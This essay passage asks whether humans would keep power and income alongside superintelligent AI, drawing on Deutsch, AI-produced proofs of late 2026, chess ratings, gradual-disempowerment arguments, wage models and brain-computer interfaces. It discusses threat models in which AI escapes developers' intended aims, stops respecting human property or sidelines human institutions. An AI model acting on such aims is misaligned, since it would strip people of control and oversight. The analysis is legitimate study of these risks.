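The physicist David Deutsch makes the more ambitious argument that no mind can be above human minds in the way that humans are above apes. In his interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*, he starts from the fact that a brain is a universal computer, meaning that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any other computer could. The brain's hardware therefore limits people only in speed and memory. If someone builds a machine that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

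Deutsch also rejects the possibility that there are concepts humans cannot grasp, as apes cannot grasp quantum mechanics. He argues that if a concept required some special organ, the organ would still only be processing signals, and an artificial device could do the same processing and pass the results to the rest of the brain. He even guesses that a chimpanzee's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes to its neurons, though he thinks it would be immoral to try.

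Damien Sullivan makes a similar point in the mailing-list post *Incomprehensible Minds*. People who expect AI often rely on the idea that all general-purpose computers can do the same computations, so he finds it incoherent for them to assume that a superintelligence would do something beyond computation.

Even if Deutsch is right about what people could understand in principle, being able to understand a plan is not much use if it takes a thousand years. Understanding each step isn't enough either. Someone reading *War and Peace* who could remember only the last ten pages they had read would understand every sentence but never learn how the story fits together, and more time wouldn't help.

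Mathematicians already run into this limit with proofs they write themselves. In 2019 Peter Scholze, one of the most gifted mathematicians alive, wrote a proof with so many interacting parts that he was not sure it was correct and doubted he could rebuild it in his head. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), he turned to Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and it confirmed the result.

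Deutsch would answer that notebooks, computers and eventually brain add-ons extend memory. But he would then be arguing that people could keep up if they upgraded themselves as fast as the machines improved, which is Musk's position, and no longer that people could keep up as they are. Patel objects that nobody has shown that human memory and speed can be expanded so easily. He also cites a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults had trouble with tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asks whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replies that they lack the right culture and motivation, not the right brains. He may be right that they have the capacity, but most people never get to use it, so it gives them little influence.

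Vinding also quotes the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Ramez Naam, who make a more modest claim. Hanson says that goldfish fail to understand people because goldfish apparently can't think in abstractions at all. Humans can think abstractly, and they have sciences of mind that apply to minds much more capable than their own. Naam takes an extreme case, a computer built from all the matter in a solar system. Physicists can calculate how much computing it could do, and they know that its distant parts would have to wait for signals travelling no faster than light. Game theorists can say something about how those parts would compete over limited resources.

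All of this seems right, and no chimpanzee could do anything like it. But general understanding often doesn't help someone win a particular contest. Anyone can learn in an afternoon how a chess engine searches for moves and why it will win, but they will still lose to it.

### The mathematics of late 2026

Several recent proofs can be used to test how well people can follow an AI that has gone beyond them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, with no days off, would take one person about 16 years.

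People knew within a day that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that Lean's proof checker is small and that programmers have written independent versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes running four separate checks, none of which found an error.

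Nobody yet fully understands the proof, the mathematician James Maynard noted, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admits he does not understand all of its arguments. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that reading a proof should give a mathematician a deep understanding of why something is true, and that he doesn't have this yet.

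Most of the 17-million-line version's length had nothing to do with how deep the argument was, so it is weaker evidence for the chimpanzee comparison than it first appears. Five days after that version, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce one of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which would take 26 days to read at the same speed. They also released a version of about 300,000 lines that puts readability first. Alpöge had already acknowledged that much of his code was unnecessary, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

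People have also begun to work out the ideas in the proof. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a 15-step outline by Rubinstein. A central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be large. A schoolchild can follow the underlying principle that a positive whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million. The proof also uses elliptic curves and theta functions, which number theorists have studied for well over a century.

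There is a lot left to do. Rubinstein's longer account runs to 265 pages, and its main inequality still depends on thirteen statements that the draft doesn't prove. Others have produced expositions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, largely with AI, and no independent human has reviewed either in full. But two weeks is a short time for this work. Experts took about three years to verify Grigori Perelman's human-written proof of the Poincaré conjecture.

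Other AI proofs have been much easier for people to follow. The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing had been open for many years when an AI system proved it on the third day of a run, and Scott Aaronson reports that human experts have gone through the proof and understood it. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, apart from the trivial cases. The paper shows that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument.

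An August result on the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis went further still. Alpöge and another mathematician independently rederived the argument, according to the paper, which lists Claude (2026) as its author.

The short proofs support Deutsch and Vinding. People had failed for years to find these arguments but could follow them once shown, whereas chimpanzees could not follow a proof of any length. The Riemann proof is less clear evidence for either side. So far the obstacle seems to be the amount of material and the unfamiliar way it combines known ideas, and there is no sign of a concept that no human could grasp. But the proof does show AI producing knowledge faster than people can absorb it, as we would expect if the reply to Deutsch is right.

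Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test. Humans posed all of these problems, so they understood the questions before any machine answered them. They could also rely on a proof they didn't understand because Lean had checked it. Nothing comparable exists for an economic policy or a military plan, where people would have to take the AI's explanation largely on trust. Even for the Riemann proof, Rubinstein wrote his account with the help of three AI systems. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that many mathematicians doubt the usefulness of proofs that teach them nothing. Their complaint is about understanding, but people could also lose influence, since following an argument afterwards does not give them a part in the decision.

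### How much room there is above the best humans

People who expect a very large gap sometimes picture a scale on which a chimpanzee scores 60, a dull human 90 and Einstein 100, with AI eventually in the many hundreds. Vinding uses chess to question this picture. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' numbers. If the weaker player is *D* points behind, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

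1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A beginner has a chess rating of about 300, and the highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3600. On those figures, human players span more than 2,500 points, and perfect play is only about 700 points above the best of them.

At a gap of 700 points, the formula gives the weaker player 1 / (1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7%, of the points. Vinding says 1.5%, close to the 1.6% for the exact gap of 718. At that rate, Carlsen could expect three or four draws in a hundred games and no wins. A beginner playing Carlsen could expect about one point in three million games.

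The ceiling of 3600 is much less certain. The volunteer-run Computer Chess Rating Lists have put the best versions of the engine Stockfish slightly above 3600 in slower games and higher in fast ones. But the lists rate engines by their games against other engines, so their ratings aren't on quite the same scale as Carlsen's. If they were, the estimate would be too low, because no engine can play better than perfectly. So the ratings don't confirm the ceiling or show exactly how far off it is.

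Chess ratings may well have a ceiling of some kind, because of draws. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. If so, a strong player who makes no serious mistake can draw even against a perfect opponent, and every such draw limits how far ahead the opponent's rating can get. The limited room at the top is therefore partly a feature of chess. In mental arithmetic, by contrast, the gap between the best human and a machine is far larger than the differences between humans. A gifted human calculator may need half a minute to multiply two eight-digit numbers, while an ordinary phone can do it billions of times a second.

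Vinding acknowledges that chess is only one example, but it does support the narrower claim that human abilities can vary enormously, so a machine at the level of a weak human may still be far from matching the best. Chess programs took more than four decades and about a million times more computing power to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion. But Go programs overtook the professionals within about a year, so the warning in other fields could be much shorter than four decades.

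The argument about influence depends less on how widely human ability varies than on what a gap of a given size does. A chess player rated 700 points below an opponent loses practically every game. A beginner is rated more than 2,500 points below Carlsen but has the same number of votes. Even an enormous gap in ability at a game doesn't produce a gap in political power when the rules of politics don't depend on that ability.

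### One pair of species

Even if the comparison holds despite all of this, it rests on a single case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks for other cases and finds that they don't fit. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, but they don't control leopards, which sometimes kill them. So there seems to be no general rule that the cleverest animal in a forest controls the others.

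Laboratory results make the pattern look even weaker. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tests designed by Herrmann and colleagues to 18 macaques and baboons, and the monkeys did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for birds. Either the tests miss something important, or animals of quite different standing in nature have much the same abilities. Either way, higher scores don't reliably go with more control.

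The usual reply is that intelligence is an advantage only past a threshold. Below it, teeth and muscles matter more, and above it the cleverer species takes over everything. Commenters under the post propose several thresholds, including weapons better than any claw, stored food and shelter, and cooperation among very large groups. This explains the leopards, but it also weakens the comparison, because humans are already past whichever threshold it was. One would need a reason to expect a second threshold above it, and the human case provides no evidence either way. The writer thinks a second threshold is possible but has seen nothing to justify 90% confidence in it. That seems about right, although a second threshold may not be necessary, since one army at Omdurman routed the other even though both were past the first.

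Another commenter questions whether the cleverer party would win even a direct confrontation. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and whoever swerves loses face. A driver who visibly can't steer will beat a rational opponent, who must swerve to avoid a crash. Being able to think of more options doesn't help in this game and might even hurt. Biologists use nearly the same model to explain why stags often give way to a rival without a fight.

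But the trick works only if the weaker party can cause a crash that the stronger one badly wants to avoid. Chimpanzees cannot threaten a forestry ministry in this way, but people in 2026 can threaten an AI, because they run the power stations, chip factories and data centres that every AI needs to operate.

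## Whether a less capable party can keep power and income

Among people, influence often doesn't follow ability. Most people who own shares in a drug company could not develop a drug, and many could not understand its accounts, but the chemists and managers still work for them. Voters who don't know how a central bank sets interest rates can vote out the government that chose its governor. A six-year-old who inherits a fortune has lawyers, bankers and tutors working for her. If the same were true between humans and AI, premise 2 would be false, and people could keep their power and income without having to threaten anyone.

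Property, law and loyalty can keep a less capable party in power, but not always. Louis XIV became king of France in 1643, at the age of four. His mother and Cardinal Mazarin governed for him and put down a rebellion, and from 1661 he ruled in person. Edward V became king of England in 1483, at twelve. Within three months his uncle and appointed protector had taken the crown, and the boy disappeared. Neither child could have defeated a competent adult, but Louis stayed king because enough capable adults supported him.

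Shareholders depend on the same kind of support. A manager who pockets the dividends faces judges, accountants and police officers who are about as capable as the manager. If AI systems were far more capable than every human, people would need other AI systems to enforce their rights, and those rights would last only as long as the systems enforced them.

### Designing the stronger party

Humans have one advantage that chimpanzees and child kings lacked. Developers decide what to train an AI to do and can try not to give it ambitions of its own, whereas a regent already has his. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality after full automation, suggest that it may be much easier to commit an AI to a policy than to commit a person to one. Rich families already use trusts to stop descendants from spending a fortune too quickly, and an AI trustee might follow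 the trust's instructions more faithfully than any human would.

Alfred Nobel's will shows that someone can keep influence with no abilities at all. He died in 1896, and committees in Stockholm and Oslo still award prizes in the fields he listed. But he can no longer change that list, for example by adding mathematics.

People who set a superintelligence's aims and then lost the ability to revise them would be in much the same position. Their original choices would keep shaping events, but nothing they or their children wanted later would have any effect.

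Very few people set an AI's aims, though, because a handful of companies do most of the designing. The rest of humanity could become politically obsolete even if AIs faithfully served their developers. MIRI's researchers also warn that developers may not succeed in giving an AI the aims they intended.

### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) argues that people could lose their influence even if no AI ever made a coordinated attempt to seize power. The version published at a machine-learning conference, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), distinguishes two reasons why institutions serve people. People control institutions directly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people in order to function. A government that ruins its population today loses taxpayers,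 soldiers and the officials who carry out its orders. If AI did the work, the fighting and the paperwork, that government would lose very little.

Oil wealth offers a rough parallel. Equatorial Guinea's government has lived largely on oil since the 1990s, and the same president has ruled since 1979 while many of his people remain poor. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it stayed one. This suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it. But Norway's government still needed its citizens to do nearly everything except supply the oil, so its example doesn't show whether such institutions would survive if a government no longer needed its citizens for anything.

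Kulveit and his co-authors expect firms to replace workers first and then decision-makers, because machines would be more competitive in both roles. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* calls this part of the argument unconvincing as stated. People would stop earning wages, but a small fraction would still own assets, and superhuman AI could invest on their behalf. The usual reply is that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. That has always been true, but people who live entirely on investments may lose everything at once, with no wages to help them recover.

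Culture could change in a similar way. AI would produce most of what people read and watch and provide some of their companionship, and the ideas that spread best might be those that exploit human weaknesses. Critics answer that people who still have money will pay for things that are good for them. But money offers little protection if AI-produced culture shapes what people want to buy.

A better answer is that AI would make it easy for everyone to write persuasively. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who mocked them, partly because few writers on their own side were as funny. With AI, a small group defending human interests might hold readers' attention about as well as a far richer group opposing those interests. This assumes a limit to how engaging a text can be, and nobody knows whether one exists.

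The political step follows from the other two. A state that taxes and employs machines can be efficient without giving citizens any real part in running it, even if elections continue. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though he has no say in the rates. But English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I lost a civil war and was executed, and James II fled from an invading army. Voters and politicians would probably notice too, and they would have a strong motive to stop the process. They might still fail if every country feared falling behind the others.

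The economist Tyler Cowen asks in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) when humans were ever in control. He expects many people to own AI, with plenty of checks and balances, and points out that one individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him. He is right about individuals, but rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, and Kulveit argues that they might stop needing this.

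Matthew Barnett, commenting on *Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and people don't generally regard that as a misfortune. But the aristocrats lost it to other humans, so the precedent is less reassuring to anyone who cares whether humans in general have a say.

*The best approaches for mitigating the intelligence curse* suggests giving every person a competitive AI representative that advises them and pursues their interests. Kulveit (2025) replies in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that companies and governments would have more powerful representatives. Someone who sues a large company today may face better lawyers, but those lawyers are still human. In future, a cheap assistant might face the best model available, running on an enormous computing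 budget. A company's AI systems could also share one goal, while millions of personal assistants would have to reconcile the different goals of their owners. Kulveit thinks that representatives would help, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens, which he fears they would lose.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the whole scenario leaves out opposition. The scenario has feedback loops that make matters worse but none that slow the process down. People react to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off political conflict before the AI exists, and the outcome could change which AI people build and where they allow it.

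This seems right about the next few years. Later, resistance would work less well, because a strike or a tax revolt hurts only those who need the work or the money. Workers' remaining leverage would depend partly on what their work was still worth.

### Why trade does not guarantee a living

The usual economic argument that human work will keep some value is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. What matters is how much of one product each gives up to make another. Suppose that an AI copy and a human can each spend an hour on mathematical proofs or on bread:

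| | Proofs per hour | Loaves per hour | Proofs given up per loaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One AI copy** | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| **Human** | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

The AI is ten times better at baking, but it gives up a whole proof for each loaf it bakes, while the human gives up only a tenth of a proof. Both therefore gain if they trade at half a proof per loaf. The human bakes for an hour and exchanges ten loaves for five proofs, when an hour of mathematics would have produced only one. The AI spends three minutes on those five proofs and gets bread that would have taken it six minutes to bake.

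This assumes that AI copies are scarce, so that an hour of baking means an hour less of mathematics. Suppose instead that anyone can add another copy at a total cost of $1 an hour. A copy bakes 100 loaves an hour, so competition pushes the price of a loaf down to 1 cent, and a human who bakes ten loaves an hour earns 10 cents. Baking is still the human's comparative advantage, since an hour of proofs would earn only 1 cent.

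Ten cents would still buy ten loaves, so the baker could still afford bread. But he would struggle to afford things that AI doesn't make cheaper. If a loaf used to sell for $2, the baker earned $20 an hour, so one hour's work paid for a night in a $20 room. At 10 cents an hour, the same night would take 200 hours' work. Gains from trade therefore do not guarantee a living wage.

*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) gives the best-known optimistic version of the argument. Suppose an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor means losing $2,000 of engineering, so it makes sense to leave the medical work to the human, even though the AI would produce five times as much value doing it. If AI made society extremely rich, people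 might also pay far more than they do now for a doctor or a haircut.

But the result changes if clinics can buy another unit of computing power for $50. The human does a fifth as much as the AI, so she can charge only about $10 if five of her appointments are as good as one of the AI's. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects in general terms that Smith's model relies on simplifying assumptions that fail in a world of strong AI. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that the principle doesn't predict how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains.

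In an update, Smith answered the point about cheap computing by arguing that people will still have to choose where to use AI, however abundant it becomes. He added that abundance makes society richer, which raises demand for AI, so using it on minor tasks takes it away from increasingly valuable uses. He expects this to continue without limit, which could happen only if valuable new uses appear at least as fast as new chips.

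When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not certain. His main worry is that AI and people both need energy and land. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their owners got rid of them because the city land and human care they needed had become worth more in other uses. Similarly, AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people couldn't afford fuel or food. Smith thinks most governments would prevent this, and wants some legal limit on the resources that data centres use. He also doubts that energy is the only obstacle to building more computing power, since the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

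Smith's argument is about economic obsolescence, but his remedy depends on political power. A government would have to pass the law that limits data centres and enforce it against the richest companies in the world.

### Wages set by the price of computing

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what would happen to wages if computers could do every kind of valuable work and computing power kept growing. He is a Yale economist and sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. He uses the term bottleneck work for work that has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. He calls the rest supplementary work, which might include hospitality, crafts and the courts.

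Restrepo explains why the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside the machines. Comparative advantage seems to suggest that AI should specialise in some of this work and leave the rest to people. That division could not last, because the AI's output would grow with the supply of chips while human output stayed the same and held back everything else.

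Wages then depend on what it would cost to replace the worker with a computer. If *A* is the value of one unit of computing power and *C* is the number of units needed to replicate someone's most computer-intensive work, that person's wage can be no higher than

*A* × *C*.

The baker in the example does a tenth as much work as a $1 copy, and so earns 10 cents. Supplementary jobs that humans keep pay less than this ceiling, because otherwise automating them would be worthwhile.

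People may still be no poorer. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. If a group of workers could produce more by setting up a zone without AI, a competitive economy would already have them doing so. Individual workers can still lose, some of them suddenly if a software advance automates the last thing they were paid well for. The result also fails if the AI-free zone has to compete with data centres for land and energy, which worries Smith too. Restrepo is less worried because AI could help expand the supply of both.

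Restrepo and Smith disagree more sharply about whether pay would keep rising. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing power settles at a fixed level, and so do wages. In Smith's account, that value rises forever. Restrepo's extended model, in which AI also does scientific research, falls between the two. Its equations imply that better technology raises the value of computing power and therefore wages, but that total output grows faster than wages do.

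In both of Restrepo's models, labour's share of national income falls towards zero. If *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and *Q* is the computing power that exists, the share in the basic model can be no larger than

*H* / (*Q* + *H*).

When computers can do as much work as all humans together, labour earns at most half of total income. When they can do 99 times as much, it earns at most 1%. If half of all workers then stopped working, output would fall by about half a percent at most, which is why Restrepo's paper is titled "We Won't Be Missed". People could still earn as much as they do now, and so avoid economic obsolescence, but lose the power that comes from being needed.

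### Office jobs since 2022

The American labour market may offer an early but ambiguous sign of output growing without workers. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, estimates that employment in the main white-collar sectors is about 3 million jobs, or 8%, below its pre-pandemic trend. He finds that most of the gap comes from roles that companies never filled, not from mass layoffs.

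The gap does not seem to reflect a slump in these sectors. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that output in finance, information, and professional and business services kept growing while employment in those sectors fell 1.9% from its peak. Private employment elsewhere rose 4.1% over the same period.

The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. Levanon assumes that white-collar employment would have kept growing by 1.9% a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. He calls the result an approximation, but thinks that even a cautious estimate would show 2 million missing jobs. Using his numbers, assuming growth of 1.2% a year instead would roughly halve the gap.

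The timing also makes AI an unlikely explanation for the start of the decline. Employment in these sectors peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, when AI could replace very little office work. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) attributes the decline not only to automation but also to companies hiring too many people during the pandemic and streamlining their operations. AI may well have become a more important cause since.

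Other workers have done better. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* lists a Wall Street Journal headline from September 2026 about Americans without college degrees having one of their best job markets in years. So far the data fit a shift away from office work much better than they fit economic obsolescence, in which people could no longer live on what they earned. But graduates have long started their careers in these sectors, and layoff announcements don't count graduates who were never hired.

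### Living on capital

Trammell and Patel start from the premise that if wages became a tiny share of income, most of the money would go to whoever owned the machines. In the past, they argue, owners who accumulated capital also helped workers. Extra hammers are worth little without extra hands to use them, so investment lowered the return on capital and raised wages. Once robots can use the hammers, this correction stops, and wealth can keep growing at the top.

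Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Many of the rest have much of their wealth in a house, which would contribute little to automated production. Trammell and Patel think the coefficient for income might settle around 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

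In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments. For example, two families might each start with $1 million. One earns 20% a year and reinvests nine-tenths of the return, while the other earns 15% and reinvests half. The first fortune grows by 18% a year and the second by 7.5%, so after 50 years the first is about 105 times as large as the second. Today the poorer family's children could make up some of the difference by working.

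Trammell and Patel therefore propose a high, progressive tax on capital. It would have to be nearly global, because owners could easily build the next robot factory in a country with lower taxes. Restrepo also considers treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates the claim that labour's share will fall to zero from the claim that only a global tax could then contain inequality. The second claim depends on further questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who ends up paying a tax. Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, complains that economists writing about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One assumption behind every plan to live on capital is that AI systems will keep treating it as human property. Smith states this assumption and says it might cease to be true.

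If that stays true, people would be economically obsolete in this future but not historically irrelevant, because events would depend heavily on what the owners wanted. People who aren't owners might be politically obsolete too. Some political economists think democracy spread because industry gave workers economic power, and that it would end if they lost that power.

Trammell and Patel disagree. They consider it hopeless to try to keep human labour essential forever, but they think democracy could survive without it, and that redistribution would become easier because governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging work. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread this destructive ability widely, for instance by making it easier to engineer a virus. They hope that people could have enough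 of this power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to devastate the world.

They offer no way to keep it within those limits. A threat frightening enough to sway a government with a robot army would probably frighten everyone else too. And a threat to release a virus works only if the authorities can't find the person making the threat, and AI could also help them find that person.

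## The case for brain-computer interfaces

Advocates of brain-computer interfaces want to change people so that they have at least some of the new ability themselves, instead of trying to restrain the machines or their owners with laws, taxes or threats.

Musk made this case in June 2016 at the Code Conference in California. According to Trusted Reviews, he said that AI would leave people far behind however fast it advanced, and that even in the benign outcome they would be like house cats. A house cat may be loved and well cared for, but it has no say in where it lives or whether it is neutered. So even someone who expects a superintelligence to be kind could want a better outcome.

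His remedy was to add a layer of AI to the brain. He called the device a neural lace, a term from Iain M. Banks's science fiction, and suggested that it might enter through the jugular vein and reach the brain in the bloodstream, ScienceAlert reports. The South China Morning Post quotes him describing it as a "high-bandwidth neural interface with your digital self". According to BioEdge's *Unless we act quickly, humans will be house pets to robots*, he also said that somebody had to build one, and that he probably should if nobody else did.

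Musk co-founded Neuralink the same year. The company tested its implant on animals for years before US regulators approved human trials in May 2023. In January 2024, surgeons in Phoenix operated on the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, according to Fortune (2025).

In 2017, Musk turned to the blogger Tim Urban to explain the larger plan, according to GeekWire. Urban's illustrated essay on Wait But Why, *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, presents the company as an attempt to redefine what future humans will be. At the time, Musk expected healthy people to be getting implants within eight to ten years. MIT Technology Review replied that the essay, at some 36,000 words, did not reveal how Musk would get from the crude brain recordings of the time to the device he wanted.

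### Licklider's partnership

The idea is much older than Neuralink. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would soon be coupled "very tightly" and think together as no brain had ever thought. He took the word symbiosis from biology, where it can describe species that live in close dependence on each other. A fig tree, for example, needs a particular insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larvae feed inside the fig.

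His evidence was a record he kept of his own working hours in 1957. He spent about 85% of his thinking time getting ready to think, by searching, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two had measured the noise the same way. Making the figures comparable took him several hours, after which he saw the answer in a few seconds. He concluded that a computer should do the routine work while the person set the goals, proposed hypotheses and judged the results.

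Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", which is close to Musk's complaint, but he proposed improving computers rather than implanting electrodes. He wanted computers that many users could share, larger memories, better programming languages, and better input and output equipment. Engineers have since built all of these. Anyone with a spreadsheet can now do in minutes the data conversion that took him several hours, so much of the gain he hoped for came without a brain-computer interface.

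He was also less hopeful than Musk about the long run. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of its work, and he was willing to concede that they would dominate in the distant future. He saw the partnership as lasting only until then, a period he guessed might be 10, 15 or 500 years. He said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years".

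### Three layers and a slow link

Musk explained his reasoning more fully in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He divides the mind into layers. The limbic system supplies basic drives such as hunger and lust, and the cortex thinks and plans. He considers phones and computers a third layer, so in his view people are already cyborgs.

He says the cortex is much cleverer than the limbic system, yet spends a great deal of effort getting it food and sex. The third layer now does this too, since data centres run dating apps. So perhaps a superintelligence would serve human brains in the same way, and people would remain useful as a source of will.

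If that is right, premise 2 is false, because the least capable layer would still determine what the others work on. Many neuroscientists reject such a neat division between old drives and new reason. A more serious weakness of the comparison is that the cortex and the limbic system share one body and die together, whereas an AI in a data centre would keep running if its user died.

Musk thinks human output is the weak point of the existing arrangement. A screen can show a person a lot at once, but the person replies by typing with two thumbs. If an AI can communicate at terabits per second and a human at bits per second, he says, then for the AI "it's like talking to a tree". At one terabit per second, the AI would be a trillion times faster than a human communicating at one bit per second. A person used to that human speed would face the same slowdown if a friend took a trillion seconds,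 or about 32,000 years, to answer yes or no.

He puts human output at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. A day has 86,400 seconds, he reasons, and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or pieces of words) in that time. This counts each token as one bit, although a word usually carries several. But his figure is about right. Take someone who types 5,000 words in a day, at five characters a word. English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can often guess the next letter. The day's typing is then

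5,000 × 5 × 1 = 25,000 bits,

and 25,000 / 86,400 is about 0.3 bits per second. If the same person also spoke 16,000 words, which is a lot but not unusual, the average would rise to about 1.2.

The average is low mostly because people spend most of the day asleep, silent or listening. While typing at 60 words a minute, this person sends five bits a second. An implant that made typing ten times faster would cut the time spent on it from 83 minutes a day to about eight, but the daily average would stay at 0.3 unless the person had more to say. The daily figure therefore exaggerates how much the link holds people back. Researchers who estimate that people make deliberate choices at about ten bits per second doubt that a better link could help much.

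Musk thinks an implant could increase the rate at which people can communicate a thousandfold, perhaps a millionfold or more. He admits that slow speech may have a benefit, since people who can say only a few things have to work out what matters most. He expects people to become more long-winded with a faster link, much as programs became bloated once computers had plenty of memory. His first computer had 8 kilobytes of memory, and an iPhone app that only displays "Hello world" now takes up megabytes, but he would still rather have the modern computer.

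### What an interface is supposed to achieve

Advocates of merging with AI have at least three goals: sending it commands faster, giving the person more ability, and keeping it tied to human wishes. A device could achieve one of these without the others. A pilot with a perfect mental link to an aircraft would steer it faster without understanding aerodynamics any better, and an AI could receive a person's wishes instantly and still ignore them.

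The most modest goal of brain-computer interfaces is to let people give computers commands faster. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), which explains the company's investment in a new interface developer, argues that technology becomes more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express their intent. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects interfaces to shorten exchanges between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds and to reduce the mental effort of asking for help.

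In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222*, Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, suggests some early uses for brain-computer interfaces. People might send text messages by thinking them, or picture a scene and have an AI draw it for a friend. He would start with headsets and eye-tracking glasses, which need no surgery, so that millions of people would get used to the idea and demand something faster. The host doubted that anyone would wear a large device on their face to send slow messages when they could take out a phone.

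AI might make a faster link between brains and computers less necessary. Musk says the biggest problem with phones is working out what the user wants, and OpenAI expects AI to interpret people's intentions from limited and noisy brain signals. But AI that can do this could probably also infer their intentions from a few typed words.

A more ambitious hope is to give people more ability by having the computer do part of their thinking. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that in the 2030s microscopic robots in the brain will connect the neocortex, the brain's outermost and most recently evolved part, to computers in the cloud. He compares this with the growth of the neocortex in human ancestors, which he says made language and art possible.

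McConaghy describes a similar progression in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A silicon "co-brain" could offer over a hundred times the storage and computing power of a biological brain, but at first a slow connection would leave most of that unused. As the connection improved, the silicon part would match the brain and then far surpass it. He thinks the result would still be the same person, because a bicycle or a keyboard already becomes part of whoever uses it. The progression ends in a "pure silicon stack" with no biological brain. Critics doubt that the original person would still be in charge by then.

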